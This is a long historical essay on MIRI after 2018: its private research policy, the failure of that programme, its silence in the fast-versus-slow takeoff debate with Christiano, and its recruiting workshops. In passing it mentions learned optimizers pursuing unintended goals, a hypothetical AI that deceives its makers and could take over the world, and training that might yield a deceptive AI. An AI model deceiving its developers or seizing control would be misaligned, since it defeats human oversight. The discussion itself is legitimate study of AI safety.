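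Yudkowsky had already written the longer account, *Six Dimensions*. An editor's note on MIRI's copy dates it to November 2017, a year before the announcement about private research. It was published on LessWrong on 30 May 2022, with reminders throughout that it was old.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Bensinger explained that some MIRI staff had wanted to release the document for years but had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. He eventually proposed publishing the original almost unedited, and Yudkowsky agreed. One reader praised MIRI for publishing something it had originally felt it could not, but Bensinger did not mention secrecy or danger as a reason for the delay.

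He also explained why MIRI had begun to share more of its thinking. It had become less confident about which research would work and more convinced that candid public discussion would help. Yudkowsky and Soares also had fewer valuable alternatives to explaining their views, because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research. This supports the view that other priorities, rather than secrecy, had kept them from writing, since secrecy would have stopped them however busy they were.

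*Six Dimensions* is about how an AGI project should be run, not the speed of takeoff, so it does not prove that the reply to Christiano was late for the same reason. But the MIRI employee who gave this account had direct knowledge of the document, and the account agrees with what Soares wrote in 2018. Soares was also delaying publication of some of his own technical work. In the announcement, he said that he had solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's older agenda, and that a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he was not spending much time on papers.

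### What MIRI still published

MIRI's public output fell around this time, though the fall began before the announcement. The best outside record is a yearly review of AI safety organisations for donors, which Ben Hoskin had written since 2016. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists the release of that year's edition. Hoskin had been greatly impressed by MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. He thought 2017 looked like something of a down year for MIRI, judged by finished papers alone. Several of those papers explained earlier results more clearly, and much of the newer work was in forum posts that outsiders found hard to evaluate.

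Hoskin judged that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. Most of the exceptions were exposition, which was odd given MIRI's change of priorities. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski explained the organisation's older mathematical agenda in *Embedded Agency*. The series is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, smaller than that world, and possibly made of parts that work against one another. Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue comparing alignment to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone has discovered Newton's laws. He also published objections to Christiano's plan for aligning AI, so he was willing to argue with Christiano in public that year, but about alignment methods rather than takeoff.

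In 2019 Hubinger and several co-authors, some from other organisations, published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They argued that training an AI system to do well on some objective may produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its developers intended. Soares had raised a version of this worry in the 2018 announcement, where he wrote that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and produced minds that want ice cream and use birth control. The paper introduced terms that alignment researchers were still refining the following year.

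The report for 2020 contains a longer list of public work. MIRI considered the most interesting to be Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Theories of agency usually start with an agent and an environment connected by fixed channels for observation and action. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary between the two depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose list of possible worlds may not include the true one, as is normally the case for any reasoner smaller than its universe. Demski highlighted four more pieces of his own work from that year, and Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI.

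Any count of MIRI's research output depends on what it includes. Riedel and Deibel, who built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, aimed at complete coverage only for traditionally formatted work published by organisations between 2016 and 2020. A count based on their database works well for a university group but badly for researchers who put much of their best work in forum posts. MIRI also cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

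MIRI kept publishing after 2018. Through 2020 it released plenty of work on agency and learned goals, but its leaders published very little on why AI might advance suddenly. The technical work did not fill that gap, because someone can accept every theorem about embedded agents and still expect a slow takeoff.

### A donor who could not see the work

Hoskin compared his task to that of a securities analyst. In December 2018 he had to assess MIRI without the published research he would normally have relied on, which he said he found very awkward. He did not want to pressure anyone into revealing dangerous ideas to get a grant, and he thought MIRI was exactly the sort of organisation that might need extreme secrecy. But he could not recommend funding people just because they said their work was important. A group with nothing to show might be protecting a discovery, but it might also have failed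 to produce anything publishable, or be enjoying the belief that it had exciting secrets.

Hoskin considered some ways donors could justify funding private research. They could rely on the researchers' moral character if they knew and trusted it well enough, but he did not think this applied to MIRI, or to many other organisations. Large donors could inspect the private work and vouch for it to smaller ones. If MIRI was doing this, he wrote, it was keeping it secret from him. Hoskin had given money to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else would do it. He decided he could not do so in good faith in 2018, and noted that MIRI already had large reserves and one of the biggest budgets in the field. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and to a small institute that studies catastrophic risks.

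His opinion had not changed much a year later. He added that MIRI's intelligent researchers probably did believe their work was important, but that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams spending years on pointless projects. He also worried that a field which hides its best work will look unproductive to potential recruits. A MIRI-funded researcher replied that donors can judge an organisation by its public output even if it has other output they cannot see. This rule is workable, but it gives MIRI no credit for its private programme, which was its largest focus.

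Another reader argued that secrecy had changed less than people supposed, because few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most academics had no interest in it, and the few who engaged with it tended to say they did not see why it would succeed. This argument has some merit, but published results had sometimes made a large difference. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and according to Hoskin this was largely because the logical induction paper had impressed one reviewer.

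MIRI reported in December 2019 that its private programme was making "steady progress" but that the concrete results were disappointing. Hoskin gave this little weight because he thought that differences in how organisations describe their progress mostly reflect how inclined they are to sell themselves. His approach was reasonable for comparing charities, but MIRI's modest report turned out to be an early sign of trouble in the programme.

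### The programme largely fails

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that it was turning away from the 2017 research programme. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, the attempt to find new foundations that did not rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. They had not proved that the approach was impossible, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it. Some staff tried to rescue the work, others moved on to different experiments, and some left. MIRI's older research on agent foundations continued.

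Part of the problem, in Soares's view, was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he expected alignment to be. Bensinger described the position similarly in 2022. As he understood it, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to help humanity survive.

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because he and his colleagues had carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI had carried it out badly, another team might succeed with the same theory. If the subject was too hard, a new team would need much more time or many more people, and if the theory was wrong, nobody should try it again. MIRI did not publish the technical details with the announcement, so outsiders could not investigate which explanation was right.

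After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and said that whatever they did next would probably not resemble the directions popular elsewhere. This was consistent, since the failure of one approach does not make another more likely to work. But outsiders could not easily assess MIRI's judgement that their methods would probably fail, because MIRI had no alternative of its own and did not explain in this report what was wrong with the methods.

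Lack of money does not explain any of this. By Hoskin's figures, MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017, $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, nearly four times the 2017 figure. Much of the increase over its original 2020 estimate of $6.8 million came from moving staff out of Berkeley and taking other precautions during the pandemic. MIRI listed contributions that year of $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. The total was roughly $1 million less than it expected to spend, but it had begun the year with about $9.35 million in cash and pledges. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because support had been strong and partly because it did not yet have firm plans to present to donors.

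MIRI said in 2018 that it could adopt a policy of keeping research private partly because funding was less of a constraint than before. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* links some of MIRI's 2017 donations to people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency. An organisation with reserves and a few large supporters can spend years on research that hardly anyone else sees, because it doesn't have to keep explaining itself to many small donors.

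### What the failure cost the fast-takeoff view

MIRI had relied heavily on becoming less confused first and on clear ideas then spreading quickly, as Soares thought they had with Bostrom's book. By the end of 2020, it had forgone most outreach for at least two years, and the research programme meant to justify this had not produced the clear ideas. MIRI had no new foundation for optimisation to publish, and its views on takeoff were no better known than in 2018.

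A success would have helped the fast-takeoff view mostly by improving MIRI's reputation. If a small group had found a usable alternative to gradient descent, people would have had reason to take its judgement about AI more seriously, even on questions the discovery did not settle. The discovery would also have lent some support to the idea that a few insights can change what AI systems are like, which matters to the argument about a missing insight.

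The failure of MIRI's research is limited evidence about takeoff, because MIRI was looking for a method that people could understand, not trying to build the most powerful AI. It had said from the start that this method might be slower than existing ones. MIRI's aim also weakens the comparison a critic could make with Engelbart's team, another gifted group that worked on its own tools and did not pull ahead of the world. The failure shows that finding such a method was hard for one small team in about four years, but not whether a laboratory that cares only about capability could find an insight that makes a weak system strong.

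## The April 2019 question about MIRI's missing reply

On 21 April 2019, while MIRI's private programme was still running, a LessWrong user called SoerenMind asked where the replies were to two essays against fast takeoff published fourteen months earlier. SoerenMind thought the essays were forceful and had been well received, but could find no rebuttal that came from an established researcher, ran longer than a comment, or was convincing in some other way. SoerenMind wondered whether the debate was over, nobody had the time or motivation to answer, or the subject was too hard to explain.

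"The longer there is no response," SoerenMind wrote in the question, the less weight they gave to the "outside view" that proponents of fast takeoff might be right. On this forum, an outside view is an opinion based on what other informed people think, while an inside view comes from working through the arguments oneself. SoerenMind had kept some belief in fast takeoff because apparently knowledgeable people held it, and was gradually giving it up because those people did not answer.

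The question also listed the benefits of a rebuttal. It would show readers how far experts disagreed and help people in AI policy set priorities, since they might have more influence if AI made a sudden leap. It might also motivate more people to work on MIRI's research, which seemed more urgent if takeoff would be fast, so MIRI had a practical interest in replying. Other people wanted a reply too, and someone posted a similar question, *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds?*, on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for researchers.

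### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, answering for MIRI, called its staff the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff and said they had not had time to write a thorough response. He mainly wanted readers to know that this did not mean Soares, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant. He said the reply was late because writing it would take time from other work, and because their views had many parts to explain.

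Bensinger mentioned two sources of the disagreement. Some people at MIRI, including Soares, suspected that the world might already have a hardware overhang, or be closer to one than other researchers believed. MIRI's staff also tended to think that AGI would be something new that depended on new insights. Bensinger illustrated this with what he called an unfair caricature, in which two people in the early twentieth century argue about a chain-reaction bomb before either understands nuclear physics. One imagines improved TNT and the other imagines a small Sun, so they disagree about how much more powerful than TNT the bomb will be. The analogy shows how two people can make very different forecasts from the same history of explosives. It is not evidence that AGI resembles the Sun, and Bensinger did not offer it as evidence.

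He said MIRI had not replied because it was trying to minimise the time its researchers spent on anything except deconfusion. He did not mention MIRI's privacy rule. He hoped to write more "before too long", and said it would be bad if people stopped working on takeoff, or on alignment research that depended on it, while they waited for Yudkowsky to have time for a blog post.

Someone later asked in the thread whether MIRI had published a longer reply, and Bensinger said it had not. Yudkowsky responded in September 2021, nearly two and a half years after SoerenMind's question. He wrote his response live in a chat because the researcher Richard Ngo had asked him to. This rough reply evidently needed much less preparation than the thorough one MIRI had hoped to write.

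Another user answered by pasting in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the brief remarks Bensinger had posted in 2018, but SoerenMind had asked for something longer.

### Answers from people outside MIRI

Lukas Gloor (2019), who did not consider himself a proponent of fast takeoff, gave the longest answer to *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* He sketched some intuitions that had kept him from finding the essays wholly convincing. He had never tested them on anyone and did not know whether committed proponents shared them, so he asked readers not to become more skeptical of fast takeoff if they found his sketch weak. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list also credits him with the question, but he wrote only the answer.)

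Gloor suggested that knowing how to learn might be the missing insight that turns a weak system into a strong one. He imagined uploading his 12-year-old self to a computer, making copies, and giving them a thousand subjective years to read the entire internet. He doubted that they would produce much of value. Copies of his 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but had some chance of producing something extremely useful, because they might plan better, divide up the work sensibly and notice when their approach was wrong. Gloor was not sure that the change between those ages would be gradual. He raised the objection that people rarely transform themselves by reading self-improvement books, and answered that most people already have access to good advice but lack the ability to pick it out and use it.

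He also argued that a takeoff could be fast without any discontinuity, because developers release new systems at intervals. If progress is steep enough around human level, a project two months ahead of its rivals could have a decisive lead. For example, if capability doubled every month, that project's system would be four times as capable as the next best one, even though progress had stayed on trend. This is a better objection to the 2018 essays than the thought experiment about teenagers, because it doesn't depend on a missing insight and much of the essays' argument is about whether jumps are likely.

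Another user, Søren Elverlin, posted notes from a reading group that had discussed Christiano's essay when it came out. The group liked it, but complained that its definition of fast takeoff mixed up clock time, continuity and whether one project pulls ahead. Elverlin also offered an example of the kind of insight Christiano had asked for. He said four key ideas about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, had cut the time needed to solve a problem from a decade to a year, then a day, then a second. Christiano objected that one of the best-known ideas, Strassen's algorithm, was slower than the textbook method for most matrices of reasonable size and that its gains were still small decades later. The arithmetic supports him on the size of the gain. For matrices with about 1,000 rows, Strassen's method needs a little over a quarter as many multiplications as the textbook method,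 but more additions. Elverlin replied that such moderate improvements would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, and that the history of algorithms was a better guide to AGI than the history of technology in general.

Donald Hobson tried to derive a fast takeoff from a simple model. In this model, a machine's intelligence depends on its builder's intelligence and resources. With fixed resources, a dog cannot build anything smarter than itself, but a team of human experts can, assuming superhuman AI is possible. Somewhere between them is a threshold at which a builder can build its equal but nothing smarter. An AI below that threshold cannot make itself smarter by redesigning itself, while each new version of an AI above it is smarter than the last. Hobson guessed that a small improvement in the builder produces an improvement more than ten times as large in what it builds. With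 a factor of exactly ten, an AI that starts 0.1% above the threshold is 1% above it after one round, 10% after two and 100% after three. Hobson thought a handful of rounds might take less than a day.

The result depends on two of Hobson's assumptions, the factor of ten and rounds that take hours. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, questioned them. He thought that computing power was limiting AI research, so a clever AI would still have to wait for its experiments. The model would work if algorithms were the only limit and suddenly became much better, but Shah pointed out that the 2018 essays had argued against that kind of jump.

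None of these answers was the rebuttal SoerenMind had asked for. Raemon, another user, linked to an earlier discussion, but a reader found mostly clarifications, arguments about terminology, and unsupported intuitions in it. Raemon reread it, agreed that it was less relevant than it had seemed, and said a dedicated response would be good. One participant was unsure whether to infer that there was little disagreement.

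Another commenter said they were in much the same position as SoerenMind. They basically believed the arguments for slow takeoff, but hadn't fully accepted them because many people still expected a fast one, and they were surprised to have seen no response in over a year. Most of their work now assumed continuous takeoff, since it seemed unwise to assume fast takeoff without a model that predicted it. MIRI's silence had therefore begun to affect people's research as well as their beliefs.

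### What silence is evidence for

MIRI's silence could mean that it had come to agree with its critics, that it still disagreed but had no good answer, or that it had a good answer but was too busy to write it down. Someone trying to learn about takeoff from that silence has to decide how likely each explanation is.

How much a reader should infer from MIRI's silence depends on what the reader knows about the group, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a reader starts out 80% sure that MIRI still disagrees with the essays and thinks there is a 20% chance that they have persuaded it. The reader expects a group that disagrees to stay silent 20% of the time, because it would usually want to defend itself, and a group that has changed its mind to stay silent 80% of the time, because few people announce that they were wrong. Out of 100 such cases, the group disagrees and says nothing in 16 (20%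 of 80), and has changed its mind and says nothing in another 16 (80% of 20). After hearing nothing, the reader should therefore be only 50% sure that MIRI still disagrees.

Now suppose the reader knows that MIRI has stopped making it a priority to explain its views, and expects silence 80% of the time whether MIRI disagrees or has been persuaded. Out of 100 cases, MIRI disagrees and stays silent in 64, and is persuaded and stays silent in 16. The reader is still 80% sure that MIRI disagrees, because silence is equally likely either way.

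MIRI's situation was somewhere between these two. It announced its change of priorities only in November 2018, so for the first nine of the fourteen months outsiders had no stated policy to explain the silence. Yudkowsky had also said in February 2018 that he hoped to write up his objections soon, and Bensinger expressed a similar hope in the thread. Such statements make a reply seem more likely if the group disagrees, so the lack of one looks like stronger evidence that it doesn't. MIRI would have protected its position better by saying that it would not reply for several years and that nobody should draw conclusions from its silence.

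Anyone who read Bensinger's comment knew whether MIRI had been persuaded, since a direct statement from a staff member is much better evidence than silence. But they couldn't tell from it whether MIRI had a good argument. SoerenMind's practice of lowering the outside view a little with each month of silence makes more sense as a way to answer that question.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has a strong reply and, if it does, a 5% chance that MIRI publishes it in any given month. After fourteen months of silence, the reader should put the chance that a strong reply exists at about 33%, and after 43 months, the time from Christiano's essay to Yudkowsky's response, at about 10%. If MIRI is so busy that the monthly chance is only 0.5%, the figures are about 48% and 45%. The silence can therefore be strong evidence against an unpublished argument or almost no evidence,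 depending on how hard the reader thinks MIRI is trying to publish.

There is decent evidence that people who disagreed with the essays were short of time. SoerenMind said that Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had both expressed interest in writing rebuttals. Someone else in the thread had moved somewhat away from fast takeoff because of the essays, but still had several counterarguments and intended to write them up someday.

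A forum exchange after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 shows how such plans were delayed. One participant still found fast takeoff plausible but was giving priority to other research. This person described an imaginary company with a new AI system about the size of a human brain. MIRI warns that the system might be deceiving its makers and might be able to take over the world, but the company releases it anyway, replying that jumps are unlikely and that no smaller disaster has given any warning. The other participant thought this scenario quite likely and would probably make arguments like the company's, though based on past trends in AI rather than a belief in slow takeoff as such. In response, the first participant considered giving the subject higher priority.

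Being busy does not fully explain the missing reply, because people find time for what they think matters, and MIRI believed that the disagreement mattered. A reader could reasonably conclude that its staff found the argument hard to make clearly, or doubted that anyone would accept it. Bensinger's remark about the many parts of MIRI's views is consistent with both explanations.

### Reasons to discount an unwritten argument

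Even a reader who accepted everything Bensinger wrote could reasonably give MIRI's position less weight. Readers can't check an unpublished argument for mistakes, and its owners miss criticism that might change their minds. If an unwritten argument kept its full weight indefinitely, any group could maintain its position in a debate by claiming to have reasons it was too busy to share. Researchers also have to choose projects in the meantime, and the commenter whose work assumed continuous takeoff at least had a model to work from.

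Yudkowsky's older case, made in his debate with Hanson and his 2013 technical report, was also available. After his 2021 exchange with Christiano was published, one reader wrote that reading the report more carefully would have taught them much of Yudkowsky's perspective earlier. The same reader could not find anyone who had connected the report to Christiano's essay. People outside MIRI could have made that connection too, since the report was public.

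Some people had heard MIRI's arguments, or related ones, and rejected them. AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah in August 2019, less than four months after the thread (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*, 2019). Shah guessed very roughly that, even without further work by people focused on the long-term future, there was a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity. His biggest reason for optimism was that he expected a gradual takeoff, which would give people time to notice and correct failures. If an AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70% or more, though with little confidence.

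Takeoff speed was thus about the most important thing MIRI could have tried to change Shah's mind about. He said that MIRI apparently still believed in fast takeoff, and that he had no clear picture of its reasons but expected them to move him towards that view. He added that he disagreed with MIRI about so much that its reasons might not move him. If he really expected the reasons to persuade him, he should already have moved part of the way rather than waiting to hear them. His doubt about being persuaded is therefore probably closer to what he believed.

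Shah had more experience with a deeper disagreement, over whether intelligence has a simple core that somebody could find and write as a program. He thought MIRI leaned towards believing it does, while he was much closer to Hanson's picture of intelligence as a messy collection of methods for particular tasks. A simple core would make a sudden leap easier to imagine, because one discovery could produce the leap. Shah had read arguments for such a core without accepting them, and he doubted that conversations would help much. An essay from MIRI about takeoff might have clarified the disagreement without changing his mind.

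He was not alone in this. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarised AI Impacts' conversations with four researchers, including himself, who thought AI safety would probably turn out well by default. All four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. AI Impacts had chosen them for their optimism, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed. But some researchers did expect gradual progress after considering at least part of the case against it.

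### Winning by default

A forum commenter gave the opposite explanation in another discussion after GPT-3's release. The discussion began with a remark that many people had changed which kind of AI catastrophe worried them, for reasons that were not entirely clear. They now worried less about Yudkowsky and Bostrom's scenario, which the commenter understood as a single project building an AI that seizes control, and more about one of Christiano's scenarios, in which obedient AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people want.

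The commenter thought Christiano's scenario had gained support through a "win by default", because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano had written detailed posts in support of his. Optimism bias probably played a part too, but the commenter considered it less important. They did not believe that people had weighed all the arguments and found Christiano's scenario more likely. The commenter accepted some of the blame. They had disagreed with the 2018 essays at the time and considered a point-by-point response, but never wrote it, even after people posted questions asking for one.

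The commenter had instead written a series of other posts that together amounted to an indirect reply. In them, the commenter argued that world output is the wrong thing to watch, because humanity could lose control of its future before the economy speeds up much. The commenter also argued that the essays should have started with how long AI would take to go from unimpressive to dangerous, and only then turned to whether one project or the whole economy would get there. The commenter compared the essays' approach to predicting greenhouse gas emissions from temperature trends, which gets cause and effect backwards. These objections were public, but someone looking for a rebuttal of Christiano could easily have missed them.

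The phrase "by default" understates Christiano's effort. He made a detailed case and invited objections, and readers could reasonably be influenced by the side that explained its reasoning. The commenter also had a stake in the debate, having found fast takeoff more plausible than Christiano did. And the claim was mainly about which catastrophe people feared, which can change even if they still expect takeoff to be just as fast.

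MIRI's silence also meant that readers who wanted to give its view due weight had to guess what that view was. The commenter and the person they were talking to had both read Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but disagreed about what the two had believed. One thought they expected a team to find a final piece of deep mathematics and pull ahead of everyone else. The other thought this was only an example of how things could go very fast, and that they mainly expected something closer to an ordinary lead of one project over its rivals. As far as the first knew, Yudkowsky had never published a full account of how he expected takeoff to go in light of modern machine learning.

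The other person accepted the explanation that Christiano had won by default, but worried that they had no good idea what percentage of people in AI safety had moved from one view to the other, or whether new people with different views had also been entering the field. SoerenMind's thread doesn't help much with this, because its participants already knew that fast takeoff had serious defenders. A newcomer unaware of that view would not have noticed that a reply was missing.

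## Recruiting and mentoring at MIRI and the programmes that followed

People who entered AI safety after 2018 got their first picture of takeoff partly from whoever taught them. In 2018, MIRI said it was not trying to build up the field. But it was also in the middle of its biggest-ever hiring push, according to *Summer MIRI Updates* (MIRI, 2018), which brought its staff face to face with many newcomers. MIRI's leaders stopped prioritising public explanation at about the time their colleagues were probably teaching more in person.

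### Workshops, summer fellows and retraining grants

MIRI's largest programme for newcomers was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of four- to five-day workshops run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches people to think more clearly. The organisers paid for everything, including flights, and housed participants in a former bed-and-breakfast on the California coast. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers looked for participants largely in communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions. Functional programmers also suited MIRI's private research, since MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional language. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher and former PayPal software engineer, handled admissions and accepted only people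 he thought were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. But MIRI wanted participants to think about AI risk whether or not they applied for a job.

MIRI held eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. By late 2019 each had about 15 participants, which suggests roughly 240 places over the two years. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that by May 2019 one participant from 2018 had joined the staff full-time, four had taken internships, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. One full-time hire from around 120 places is a low yield, though MIRI hired more people afterwards. The participants MIRI did not hire may matter more to the takeoff debate than the few it did, because several took what they had learned at the workshops to other safety organisations.

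MIRI and CFAR ran a summer retreat of about two weeks for more mathematical newcomers, called the AI Summer Fellows Program in 2018 and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in 2019. In 2017, 50 people applied for 20 places. In 2018, more than 170 applied for 30, and the acceptance rate fell from 40% to less than 18%. Six interns also attended in 2018 during their ten weeks at MIRI. That August, some of MIRI's interns spent a weekend discussing open problems with interns from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. CHAI (2018) lists seven participants from MIRI, including Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI's staff the following year.

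The smallest programme paid programmers to retrain. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for it in June 2018 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, 2018). Under the plan Open Philanthropy described, each person would receive a stipend for three to six months so they could leave their job and move into work on AI risk. MIRI made two such grants in 2018, totalling $54,000. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

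MIRI had set out to add about ten research staff by the end of 2019. It added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI (2019) said in *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* that its hires and job trials typically came from its workshops for computer scientists. It planned ten more workshops for 2020 and about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Secrecy may have made recruiting harder, as MIRI had predicted, but recruiting was still growing at the end of 2019, more than a year after the announcement about private research.

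### What newcomers heard about takeoff

CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) promised participants a "breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective on AI safety". The workshops for computer scientists were less tied to one organisation and covered forecasting, different views on where the technical problems lay, several possible research directions, and advice on how to reason well. Neither programme's description mentions takeoff, so it is hard to know how often anyone defended fast takeoff in class. But participants lived alongside MIRI's staff for days and could ask them about it over dinner, which most people who had only read the 2018 essays could not do.

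Shlegeris taught classes and led discussions at the workshops, so his own views give some idea of what participants heard. In April 2022, after leaving MIRI, he wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Shlegeris 2022) that he had kept implicitly assuming fast takeoffs when he pictured how AGI would arrive, even after he had mostly come to expect slow ones. If he made the same assumption in 2018 and 2019, he probably passed some of it on without arguing for it. A teacher who assumes that AI will look harmless until shortly before it becomes overwhelming will tell students that only people already worried about AI will work on alignment in time, and students can absorb that conclusion without ever discussing takeoff.

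This kind of teaching can spread a view effectively, but students who absorb an assumption this way have no counterargument when they later read a detailed argument against it. The same could have happened to Shlegeris, who did not realise how much he had been assuming until a few days before he wrote his essay.

Newcomers in 2019 were already learning from people who disagreed with MIRI as well as from MIRI itself. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session that November, Shlegeris said that the field was growing awkwardly because many of the people joining it had quite different pictures of the problem. He asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts would think their research direction misguided.

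MIRI thought its outlook spread slowly and through personal contact. In the 2018 announcement, it said that many people who come across its writing find its outlook weird or silly and never change their minds. It said that many of those it eventually convinced had the same reaction at first, and changed their minds only after months or years of exposure. It advised anyone who might be in this second group to start early by reading Yudkowsky's books, attending a workshop or spending time with people at MIRI.

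If that is right, ending the workshops would limit the spread of MIRI's view of takeoff more than that of Christiano's, which a reader could pick up from one essay in an evening. MIRI's account also has a less flattering interpretation. People who spend months among colleagues with a strong shared opinion may come to agree because the opinion is correct, or because it has become familiar and their friends hold it. MIRI recognised this possibility and addressed its advice to readers who thought they would change their minds because MIRI was right, not because it had tricked them. But newcomers cannot easily tell in advance which of these will happen to them.

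### Why the workshops stopped

MIRI held its last workshops for computer scientists in late 2019 and early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and as of 2023 it had no plans to hold more. MIRI (2019) announced that year's summer programme as the fifth in the series, and it was apparently the last in that form. Shlegeris was still managing the retraining grants in November 2019, but MIRI did not mention the grants, the workshops or the summer programme when it reported on 2020.

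The pandemic is enough to explain why the workshops stopped in the spring of 2020. They depended on flying strangers to California and housing most of them in shared rooms, and in March MIRI moved much of its staff out of Berkeley to more rural areas. Three months earlier, MIRI had planned to increase the number of workshops from eight to ten, so it had not already decided to wind them down. However, it was considering a shorter summer programme for 2020 before anyone knew about the pandemic.

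In 2018 MIRI wanted programmers because its new research could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas its older work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. By the end of 2020 the new research had largely failed, and MIRI reported that some of the staff who had worked on it were leaving, so it no longer had much reason to search for dozens of engineers a year. The pandemic does not explain why the workshops never came back, since other organisations were training newcomers in person by 2022 and MIRI could presumably have done so too.

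MIRI's later hiring advice supports the same conclusion. In 2022 Bensinger wrote that MIRI was looking for people with promising new ideas about alignment, which it found very rare, and for executives who could run large projects with little help from Yudkowsky. Hardly any newcomer fits either description. The pandemic therefore probably interrupted the workshops, and the failure of the research programme probably explains most of what followed, though MIRI has not said why it left the workshops suspended.

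### Shlegeris, Hubinger and the referrals to Redwood

Bensinger advised people who did not fit those descriptions to consider Redwood Research, a newer alignment organisation that he said was much more eager to hire engineers than MIRI was. Looking back on 2021 and 2022, MIRI said that it had helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and that it had often directed researchers and engineers to Redwood if they did not obviously suit MIRI's own far more unusual and constrained research.

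Shlegeris had also gone to Redwood. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him in an interview as Redwood's chief technology officer and the leader of its interpretability research, which studies what is happening inside AI systems. MIRI was therefore sending engineers to an organisation where one of the leaders had come to expect a slow takeoff. This is the clearest evidence that MIRI gave up influence over newcomers, since they had come to MIRI first and it chose to send them elsewhere. It had good reasons, since it liked Redwood's research and had few suitable jobs of its own. Engineers who went to Redwood did not necessarily adopt Shlegeris's view of takeoff, but they were less likely to spend months or years among MIRI's staff, which was how MIRI thought people came to understand its outlook.

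Shlegeris's 2022 essay is also one of the better records of someone close to MIRI changing their mind. He wrote that he had been "mostly persuaded of slow takeoffs", but did not say who or which argument had persuaded him. The essay is mainly about what follows from the change. If takeoff is fast, the danger of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who are already worried will do most of the alignment research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it, as in an ordinary field of science. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear early in weaker systems that do not threaten anyone's survival, and companies will work hard on them for commercial reasons. Those who worry about catastrophe should then try to predict which problems the companies will neglect.

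Shlegeris gave the example of using current AI systems to help people evaluate the answers of the next ones, which is the basis of several alignment proposals, including one of Christiano's. He had once thought that nobody outside the alignment community would have come up with such proposals. He now expected developers to use the simple versions as a matter of course, and thought alignment researchers' contribution was to work out how far those methods could go. He also realised that he had sometimes misunderstood colleagues because they were assuming a slow takeoff and he was not.

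His case counts against the idea that fast-takeoff views declined only because newcomers never heard them defended. He had worked at MIRI for years, taught its workshops and had access to its private discussions, yet he changed his mind. One case can't show how common this was, but he was persuaded, regardless of how the field's membership was changing.

Hubinger interned at MIRI in 2018, joined the staff in 2019, and later moved to Anthropic. When MIRI hired him, he planned to work on a problem in amplification, one of Christiano's proposals for aligning AI. In 2020 he began mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu. Shimi wrote an explanation of universality, another of Christiano's ideas, and Xu wrote about whether ordinary training methods would produce an AI that deceives its developers.

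MIRI's staff therefore continued to teach newcomers after the workshops stopped, though on a much smaller scale. But newcomers with a mentor at MIRI did not necessarily learn MIRI's position on takeoff. None of the work Hubinger picked as his highlights of 2020 was about takeoff speed. MIRI also took pride in letting its researchers form their own views of the alignment problem. Hubinger, for example, spent much of his time on ideas from Yudkowsky's main opponent in the takeoff debate.

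### The courses that grew from 2021

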